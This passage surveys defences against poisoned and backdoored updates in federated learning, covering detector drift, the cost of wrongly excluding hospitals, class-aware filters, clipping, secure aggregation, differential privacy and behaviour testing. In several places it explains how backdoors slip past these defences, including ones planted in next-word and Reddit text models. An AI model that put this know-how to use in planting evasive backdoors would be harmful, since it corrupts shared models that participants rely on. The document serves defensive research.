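### Drift over training

Honest updates also change as the model learns. This mainly affects detectors trained on earlier rounds, such as autoencoders and elliptic envelopes, but it also affects kernel methods with a fixed width.

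Honest updates can get closer together while the angles between them grow. Suppose each honest update is the sum of a part that all clients share and an individual part, with all these parts at right angles to one another. If every part has length 1 early in training, the squared distance between two honest updates is 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.5. If the shared part later shrinks to length 0.1 and each individual part to 0.3, the squared distance falls to 0.18 and the cosine similarity falls to 0.1.

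A detector that learned the early distances would now accept poisoned updates several times as long as the honest ones, and one that learned the early angles might reject nearly every honest client. Relearning the baseline regularly helps with both problems, but it also gives attackers a chance to shift the baseline gradually.

### What exclusion costs

Malkani's experiments show what a false alarm can cost. He trained models without each hospital or region in turn, and compared them with models trained when everyone took part honestly. He then let the same hospital attack, to separate the effect of losing its data from the damage done by its poisoned updates. With the median as the defence, the results for the largest participant in each data set were:

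| Task | Participant's share of the data | Change from losing its honest data | Further change from its attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 41% | −19.1 points | +0.3 points |
| Breast cancer survival | 29% | −4.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skin lesions | 53% | −7.5 points | −3.8 points |

These figures cover only the remaining participants' patients. For heart disease, nearly all the apparent attack damage came from losing the hospital's honest data. A server that excluded this hospital by mistake would cause the same loss without preventing any attack. The aggregation rule also matters, since losing the same hospital caused a drop of only 8.2 points with plain averaging.

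The excluded client usually has even more to lose. Across all the rules Malkani tested, the worst heart-disease result came from excluding the Hungarian hospital, which made the model 34.4 points less accurate on that hospital's own patients. The largest such loss for skin lesions was 42.0 points. A hospital could limit these losses by training its own model. The models tested were simple, and no collaboration had more than six members. In a system with thousands of clients, excluding one would usually affect the others much less, but it could harm the excluded client just as much.

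An aggregation rule that gives some clients less weight can help others. The geometric median raised accuracy on the smallest skin centre's images from 76.6% to 91.3% but lowered overall accuracy from 49.6% to 44.2%.

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which excluding clients with rare data reinforces existing inequalities. A filter can create this loop because, once the server excludes a client, the model stops learning from that client's data and continues to perform badly on it. The client's next update is then likely to be large and unusual again, so the filter keeps excluding the client.

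Overestimating the number of attackers makes this problem worse. When Sun and colleagues configured their filter for four attackers but included none, overall accuracy was stable. But in the worst case, the share of influence that honest clients kept fell from 84% to 61%, with high-loss clients weighted more heavily.

### Comparing clients with similar data

A natural repair is to compare each client only with others that have similar data. *BoBa* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) infers which classes a client has from its update to the last layer. Training on a truck image raises the model's output for trucks and lowers its outputs for other classes, so the total change for each output indicates which classes are common in the client's data.

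The server then forms one group per class and puts each client in about the same number of groups. Within each group, it finds the half of the members closest to each client and gives each of those members a vote. Clients with more votes get more weight in the average.

In the main tests, five of 50 clients were malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, four backdoor attacks succeeded between 18% and 96% of the time without a defence, but less than 1% of the time with BoBa. All four succeeded more often with Krum than without a defence. Accuracy on clean images was 70% to 72% with BoBa, slightly higher than without a defence. BoBa continued to work well until attackers made up about 30% of clients.

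However, the clients' data did not differ much. Wang and colleagues divided 60% of the images evenly, sorted the rest by class into 1,000 batches, and gave each client 20 batches. If they assigned the batches at random, a client's share of each class would typically differ from 10% by only about three percentage points. Attack success also stayed low when they sorted more of the images, but with 20 batches per client, even their most uneven split would be much less uneven than one with an alpha of 0.1.

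BoBa's voting could also strip an honest client of nearly all its influence if it has few close neighbours, even though BoBa doesn't formally remove it. A client's weight is proportional to $e^K$, where $K$ is its number of votes, so a client with five fewer votes than another gets about 1/148 of the other's weight.

Sun and colleagues' defence, FUSE, makes the comparison more directly, using 20 trusted labelled examples per class. The server uses these examples to calculate the update that each class would produce on its own, then finds the non-negative combination of these class updates that best matches the client's update. A client whose data is 70% trucks and 30% dogs should match a 70:30 combination, whatever the size of its update. The server first rejects updates that are implausibly large, then those that fit worst.

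On the three image data sets, FUSE rejected at most 1.7% of the highest-loss honest updates and caught 96% to 99.8% of poisoned ones. On news articles, it rejected 9.7% and caught 85.7%, averaged over seven attacks. Against one of those attacks, it caught no poisoned updates and rejected 68% of the highest-loss honest ones.

FUSE assumes that clients differ in their mix of classes but that each class looks the same everywhere. Two hospitals with different scanners could break this assumption. The tests also used an alpha of 1, which makes the differences between clients fairly mild. An attack designed to fit the class updates lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 65.6%, compared with 82.4% in clean training. Even so, FUSE is good evidence that a small amount of trusted data can separate many cases that update length cannot.

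### Learning a baseline from clean rounds

*GShield* assumes that the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds are free of attacks and uses them to learn how similar honest clients usually are. It clusters the last-layer updates in each of these rounds, then records the mean and standard deviation of the cosine similarities in the larger cluster. In later rounds, it rejects clients whose similarity is too far from the recorded mean.

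In the tests of GShield, half of the 50 clients took part in each round, and alpha was 0.5. After five clean rounds, 25% of clients began flipping labels. On one network-traffic dataset, the model correctly classified 76.8% of the targeted class with GShield, compared with at most 0.2% with FLAME, Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. The advantage was smaller on handwritten digits, where GShield reached 97.9% and the other defences 85% to 87%.

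Lengthening the opening phase from five clean rounds to 15 raised recognition of the targeted class on only two of the four data sets. It lowered recognition on the other two, from 76.8% to 62.3% on the network traffic and from 97.9% to 88.4% on the digits.

The baseline is also open to the problem it is meant to solve. If the smaller cluster in the opening rounds contains honest clients with rare data, GShield excludes them from both the model and its definition of normal behaviour. These tests measure how well the model recognises the attacked class, so they don't show how often GShield excludes honest clients with other unusual data.

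### Reducing influence instead of removing clients

When it is unclear whether a client is malicious, the server can reduce the client's influence instead of excluding it. One simple method, centred clipping, limits how far each client's update can be from a reference point, such as the previous round's combined update. The server shortens any difference longer than a fixed length $\tau$ to $\tau$, so a difference of $2\tau$ is halved and one of $10\tau$ is reduced to a tenth.

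Centred clipping did well in both sets of experiments that included it. In Karimireddy and colleagues' test without attackers, it matched plain averaging at 98.8% accuracy. When a fifth of the clients copied one honest client, it reached 91.5%, while the median reached 64.3%. In Malkani's tests without attackers, it was within 0.2 points of unweighted averaging on two data sets and 2.5 points better on the third.

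Centred clipping gave uneven protection, however. With one attacking hospital, average accuracy on the heart-disease data was 65.0% with centred clipping and 64.3% with plain averaging. The server also has to choose $\tau$, and any poison within that distance keeps its full effect. Another way to reduce the effect of a filter's mistakes is to readmit some rejected clients, as FedDLAD does.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) let the server learn how much weight to give each client. They argue that equal weights are a poor choice after filtering. For example, if the server has removed two of the three clients with truck images, the third may need extra weight.

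Their method, FedLAW, takes two exchanges per training step:

1. Clients send their gradients for the current model, and the server uses the existing weights to make a trial model.
2. Clients send back their losses and gradients for the trial model.
3. The server raises the weights of clients whose first gradients agree with the weighted average of the second ones, and lowers the weights of clients with high losses.
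4. It keeps only the $s$ largest weights, sets the rest to zero, and limits each remaining weight to at most $t$.

Because of the fourth step, FedLAW still removes clients. With ten clients, $s = 8$ and $t = 1/8$, it must drop two clients and weight the others equally. A larger $t$ allows unequal weights, but the server still needs an estimate of the number of attackers, much like a contamination setting.

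In an MNIST run with ten clients, very uneven data and 40% attackers, the honest clients' weights quickly settled and the attackers' weights stayed low. The attackers reversed their gradients, which makes them relatively easy to identify.

The third step could work against honest clients with rare data. If the shared model performs poorly on a client's data, the client reports a high loss and receives less weight, whereas fair federated learning would give it more. Malicious clients can also report false losses. FedLAW may therefore balance the classes better among clients with ordinary losses, but it does not clearly help those most at risk of exclusion.

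### Mixing updates first

Another repair makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into small buckets and averages the updates in each. With two updates per bucket, the variance between honest buckets is half that between single updates. In the test with no attackers, this raised accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% with the median, and from 82.6% to 97.3% with the geometric median.

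The drawback of bucketing is that one poisoned update contaminates its whole bucket. If ten of 50 updates are poisoned, about nine of the 25 pairs contain at least one, so the contaminated share rises from 20% to about 36%. Removing those nine pairs would also discard about eight honest clients. Bucketing is also impractical for very small groups. As Malkani notes, pairing six hospitals leaves only three buckets.

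*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that random buckets reduce the differences only on average, so they help little in some rounds, and those rounds give attackers their best opportunity. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead. With $n$ clients and up to $f$ attackers, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself. This gave more stable results in the paper's experiments.

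But nearest-neighbour mixing greatly reduces the influence of rare clients. In the example with groups of 40 and ten, the server averages each update from the large group only with others from that group. It averages each update from the small group with the other nine and 30 from the large group. If the server then takes a plain mean of the results, the small group's influence falls from 20% to 5%. This is useful if the ten are attackers, but ten honest hospitals would lose just as much influence.

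Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, combine the predictions of clients' models instead of their weights. They warn that clustering very long updates can misclassify honest clients, so they reduce each client's model to one number, its cosine similarity to the current shared model. The server clusters these numbers, selects models near the median of the cluster it considers honest, and trains the shared model to imitate their predictions on additional data that need no labels.

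Reported accuracy is above 80% and attack success is below 17% on three image data sets with heterogeneous clients. However, a client with rare data has to pass two tests of typicality before its model can contribute. The model must first join the main cluster and then be close to that cluster's median.

### Letting clients keep their own final layer

All these repairs try to train one model for all clients. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* that this is a mistake when clients' data differ in kind. In their method, clients share the layers that extract features, but each trains its own final layer. The server applies robust aggregation only to the shared layers.

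In the setting analysed, the error bound contains no permanent term for differences between clients, because the final layers can adjust for those differences. The earlier lower bounds don't apply because the clients no longer need one model that suits everyone.

The approach could also make false alarms less harmful. If the server wrongly rejects a hospital's update to the shared layers, the hospital can still adapt its own final layer to its patients. But its model will lose accuracy if the shared layers never learn the features needed for its rare cases, so the server still needs a way to choose which updates to accept.

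## Should a server inspect individual updates at all?

A filter has to read each client's update, which can reveal the client's private data. Filtering may also be unnecessary if simpler defences work well enough, or it may be less effective than testing how each client's model behaves.

### What an update can reveal

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard. In a network that predicts the next word, each word in the vocabulary commonly has at least one weight that changes only if the client typed that word. The server can list the words someone recently typed by checking which of these weights changed.

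Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so clients can use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates from the server. The server can then learn that someone in the round typed a particular word, but not who typed it.

In the simplest version, every pair of clients agrees on a random number for each weight, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Totals wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Suppose three clients send updates for one weight, scaled to whole numbers, and totals wrap around at 1,000:

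| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 20 | +617, +254 | 891 |
| 2 (honest) | 30 | −617, +881 | 294 |
| 3 (poisoning) | 400 | −254, −881 | 265 |

The third client's total is −735, which wraps around to 265. The three numbers the clients send add up to 1,450, which wraps around to 450, the true sum of the updates.

The poisoned update is by far the largest, but its client sends the server the smallest number. Random masks make each number sent equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, whatever the update, so a detector can't use these numbers to tell which update is poisoned. The server may notice that a sum of 450 is high for three clients, but three updates of 150 would give the same sum.

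Masks also rule out Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which all need individual values. Replacing a filter with robust aggregation therefore doesn't solve the privacy problem.

The full protocol also has to handle phones that disconnect before sending their numbers, because their masks no longer cancel. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), Bonawitz and colleagues let the remaining clients help the server reconstruct the missing masks. With 500 clients and 100,000 weights, the server needed 2.0 seconds of computation when no clients dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did. *LightSecAgg* (2021) calls this reconstruction a major bottleneck when there are many users.

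The protocol doesn't check what clients send. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a client could, for example, double its real values without the server noticing. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that an attacker can submit any erroneous weights, and that a server without validation data will have difficulty detecting this.

### Scoring groups of clients

The server can run secure aggregation on small groups and score each group's sum. This makes detection harder, because the random variation in a sum grows with the square root of the number of clients. In a group of five, a lone attacker's change must be about 2.2 times as large to stand out as clearly as it would in a single update.

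Removing whole groups also discards many honest clients. If ten of 50 clients are poisoning and the server forms ten random groups of five, only about three groups contain no attacker. Even a perfect detector would remove about 24 of the 40 honest clients.

Overlapping groups can narrow the search for an attacker. Suppose the server arranges 100 clients in a 10 × 10 grid and obtains a secure sum for each row and column. A single attacker makes one row and one column look abnormal, and their intersection identifies the client. Two attackers in different rows and columns produce four intersections, two of which are honest clients. More sums would resolve the ambiguity, but they would also reveal more about individual updates. With 100 independent sums, the server could calculate every client's update.

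*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* describes FedGT, which uses this kind of group testing to identify malicious clients. It also describes PEAR, which computes similarity signals from encrypted updates and uses those signals to weight the clients. PEAR avoids forming small groups, but working with encrypted numbers takes much more computation.

### Proofs, protected hardware and partial inspection

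A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show that its update meets a condition, such as a maximum length, without revealing the update. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues judged that even one such proof would take more resources than their entire protocol. They also describe Prio, a method of checking that takes fewer resources. Each client splits its data among several servers, which check it together, but the data stay private only if the servers don't collude.

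A proof of maximum length also provides much less protection than a detector. It stops a client from sending an enormous update, but not from sending a backdoor that fits within the limit.

Protected hardware could run any of the detectors unchanged. Clients would send encrypted updates to a part of the server's processor that the server's owner can't read, and only the average would leave it. The clients would have to trust the manufacturer and the program. The 2016 paper by Bonawitz and colleagues suggests such hardware for the much smaller job of setting up the clients' encryption keys, partly because a short program is easier to audit. Even a list of rejected clients could reveal something about their data, since a hospital that the filter rejects every round probably has unusual patients.

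The server can also inspect only part of each update. *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* (Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues) inspects only the last layer's biases, the constants that a network adds to its output scores. In the paper's smaller CIFAR-10 network, these are ten of the 537,610 numbers. With ten clients, one of them malicious, the method cut attack success from 91.0% to 8.3%, while accuracy fell from 79.5% to 73.7%.

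The published rule may explain the loss of accuracy. A client passes only if its smallest bias change is above the round's 75th percentile, so the server rejects about three-quarters of the clients in every round. With one attacker among ten clients, it would reject at least six of the nine honest ones.

The attack success rate on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers was 0.84% when 10% of clients were attackers, but 98.7% when 30% were. Adding a rule that reverses changes on which too few clients agree reduced the 98.7% rate to 1.5%.

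Partial inspection reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. BoBa, described earlier, infers the mix of classes in a client's data from its last-layer update. For a hospital, this could reveal how many patients have each disease.

### Noise that hides the client also hides the poison

Clients can also protect their data with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the result of a calculation. The parameter ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. In the local version, each client caps the length of its update and adds random noise before sending it.

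Suppose clients limit their updates to length 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the digit-recognition network's 1,663,370 weights. The noise in each update has a length of about 12.9. To raise the squared distance between two updates by three standard deviations, a poisoned update would have to differ from an honest one by about 1.05 before the noise, which is more than the length of an honest update.

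With twice the noise, the required difference is about 2.1, but two updates of length 1 can differ by at most 2. The server would therefore struggle to tell an honest update from its exact opposite in a single comparison. PCA could still help against collusion by combining many comparisons. By the earlier formula, it would begin to detect ten colluding clients out of 100 if their shared push were longer than about 0.76.

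Independent noise partly cancels when the server averages the updates. With 10,000 clients per round, the noise in the average would have a length of only 0.26, so a model can learn even when individual updates are too noisy for a detector to work.

*Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Alonso and Alishahi, 2024) reports that, for values of ε between 0.1 and 1, an autoencoder caught 77.7% of the poisoned data but discarded 83.6% of the clean data. Discarding 83.6% of all the data at random would have caught more of the poisoned data. However, the experiments scored batches of MNIST images rather than model updates, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering weights.

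The conflict disappears if the server adds the noise after filtering and averaging. The detector then runs on the original updates, but clients have to trust the server with them.

### Clipping instead of filtering

Norm clipping is much simpler than filtering. The server shortens any update longer than a limit $M$ to length $M$ and leaves the others unchanged:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)} .$$

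A server that limits the size of each update doesn't need to decide which clients are malicious. With 30 equally weighted clients and a limit of 3, no client can move the average by more than 0.1 in a round.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested a limit on the length of updates in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using the same collection of 3,383 writers, with 30 taking part in each round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest updates were mostly shorter than 2. Even with an attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little noise helped. Without any defence, the attack was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

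*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that compromised clients are much rarer in practice than in most experiments. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of clients would control 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for attackers who alter only data, and 0.01% for attackers who alter the weights. At the paper's estimate of about $25 per device, even 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million, not counting the cost of running the attack.

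With plain averaging, their untargeted attacks at these rates had the following effects on accuracy:

| Data set | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Poisoned weights, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, but elsewhere they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant. By that standard, all three attacks on weights did serious damage. They have stronger evidence for simple defences. With robust rules, attacks by 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model as well as rules that need more computation. Limiting how much data each client can contribute also worked well against poisoned data.

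When attackers are rare, a filter's false alarms also do more harm than its detections do good. Suppose 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server samples 50 clients in each of 1,000 rounds. It would receive about five poisoned updates, and a filter with a 5% false alarm rate would discard about 2,500 honest ones.

### Where clipping falls short

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results don't show that clipping stops backdoors. They based their assumed shares of compromised clients on surveys and discussions with experts rather than counts of real attacks. They also assumed that the operator can keep out fake accounts.

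*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the clipping test on Reddit comments. With clipping, three backdoors still worked about 60% to 70% of the time. When clients added noise with an ε of 1.7, the rate fell to between 43% and 55%.

An attacker can also plan for the limit. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes an attacker who anticipates how other clients' updates will change the model. This produced strong backdoors even when the attacker had few opportunities to take part. The paper concludes that clipping is still necessary against extreme updates but needs to be combined with other defences. It reports that Krum, Multi-Krum or the median could mitigate this attack. However, Multi-Krum didn't stop the ordinary backdoor in Wilkerson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where attack success was 99.8% on the smaller network.

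Clipping doesn't completely avoid the privacy problem either. Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure an update's length, and a malicious client won't shorten its own update. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest combining clipping and secure aggregation with proofs that each update is within the length limit, but in 2019 they considered doing this efficiently an open problem.

### Filtering only when an attack is suspected

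If attacks are rare, the server can check each round for signs of an attack and filter only when it finds them. In the earlier example with five poisoned updates in 1,000 rounds, suppose a warning test flags 80% of attacked rounds and 1% of clean ones. The filter would run in about 14 rounds and discard about 35 honest updates instead of 2,500.

Zhang and colleagues use a version of this idea in their LOF defence, which compares the outputs of clients' models. Their filter has a second stage with a lower threshold, which runs only if the suspicious clients are more than a set distance from the others. They warn that without this check, the second stage could flag nearly half of the remaining clients when nobody is attacking. They set the distance using early rounds, when they expect attackers to stay inactive.

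The BaFFLe defence tests the combined model instead of each client's update. Validating clients compare the model's errors on each class with those of earlier accepted models, then vote on whether to reject it. This works with secure aggregation because the test doesn't need individual updates. But rejecting a model wastes the whole round's training and doesn't identify the attacker.

A backdoor may also leave the result of the warning test unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where 40% of clients were attackers, the attack success rate still averaged above 45% with BaFFLe. BaFFLe worked better on text than on images because the text backdoor changed the errors on clean data more.

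After a warning, the server could ask clients to repeat the round in small groups. But an attacker could behave honestly during the repeat, and a dishonest server could raise false warnings to see more of the clients' data.

### Testing what a model does

A server can test how each client's model behaves instead of examining its weights. Zhang and colleagues run 100 clean examples of each class through every model and measure how differently the model responds to each pair of examples. They treat two clients as similar if their models separate the examples in similar ways.

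They compared this with an autoencoder that scores weights, using ten clients and an alpha of 0.9. Averaged over five data sets, the results were:

| Method | False alarm rate | Missed attackers | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs with LOF | 1.6% | 0.6% | 97.0% |
| Weights with an autoencoder | 25.0% | 15.0% | 56.8% |

The difference is large, but it may not all come from using outputs instead of weights. The autoencoder flags every client with an above-average error, which causes many false alarms whatever the input. There are also only ten clients, and with an alpha of 0.9 their data differ only mildly.

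Clean examples can also help directly. *WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) scores each client's model on a validation set and uses a Weibull distribution to identify abnormal scores. For models that detect network attacks, it raised the F1 score by 1% to 14% compared with other defences.

*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) avoids the need for trusted data by feeding random noise to the models. For each model, the server averages the activations (the values inside its layers) over 100 noise inputs. An autoencoder trained on the shared model's activations then scores the clients. In tests with 50 clients, 2% to 20% of them malicious, this method protected models better than the alternatives tested but took more computation.

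Hallaji and colleagues gave each client a random sample of the images, so the clients' class shares would have been similar, although the paper describes the data as heterogeneous. This made the test easier than it appears. The shared model is also a poor reference if it already contains a backdoor.

The method based on reported losses needs neither trusted data nor individual updates. In its test, five clients trained on MNIST while one reported false losses, and the shared model's accuracy was 84% with the defence and 41% without it. This result is hard to interpret because plain federated averaging doesn't use reported losses, so false losses alone should not reduce accuracy. A client that poisons its weights could also report a normal loss.

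An outside organisation can supply the trusted data instead. In *FL-OA* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues have the server forward each update to an auditor with its own clean data set. The auditor trains a reference model and compares it with the most important weights in each update. The server doesn't have to collect data, but a second organisation sees the updates, and the auditor's data may not resemble the clients'.

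These approaches expose different information and require different data:

| Signal | What an outsider sees | Trusted data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scores | Each update | None for some methods, clean earlier rounds for others |
| Outputs or validation scores | Each client's model | Clean examples for the same task |
| Activations on random noise | Each client's model | None |
| Reported loss | One number per client | None |
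| Outside audit | Each update, seen by two organisations | Clean data held by the auditor |

In most cases, testing a model's behaviour is no more private than scoring its weights. Its main advantage is that it may detect backdoors that barely change the weights. The evidence favours testing behaviour if an operator already has suitable clean examples and access to individual models.

### What deployed systems do

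Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that federated learning applications in practice used only plain averaging to aggregate updates. Their examples were Gboard's word prediction, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit risk prediction at WeBank. This is evidence that large systems ran without filters at the time, but it doesn't show whether anyone attacked them or what they do now.

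For hospitals and banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make poisoned weights unlikely. These safeguards reduce the risk of deliberate attacks but don't prevent faults. In a group of ten hospitals, one faulty client is 10% of the total, far above the shares of compromised clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume for phones. Such a group may be small enough for staff to contact a flagged hospital before excluding it.

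F-Secure's three-month trial provides more direct evidence about filtering. Most of the repeatedly flagged clients that the company investigated were legitimate. But the shared model in the trial wasn't a neural network, so the trial doesn't show how often a filter would wrongly flag clients that train one.

The production argument is weakest when strangers train a language model together over the internet. The low attack rates assumed for phone keyboards are not a good reason to leave out a filter there, because organisers who let anyone join can't rely on contracts, and one person may be able to create many accounts. Each participant may also train on a large share of the model's data, so a few attackers could have much more influence than the same number of phones among millions.
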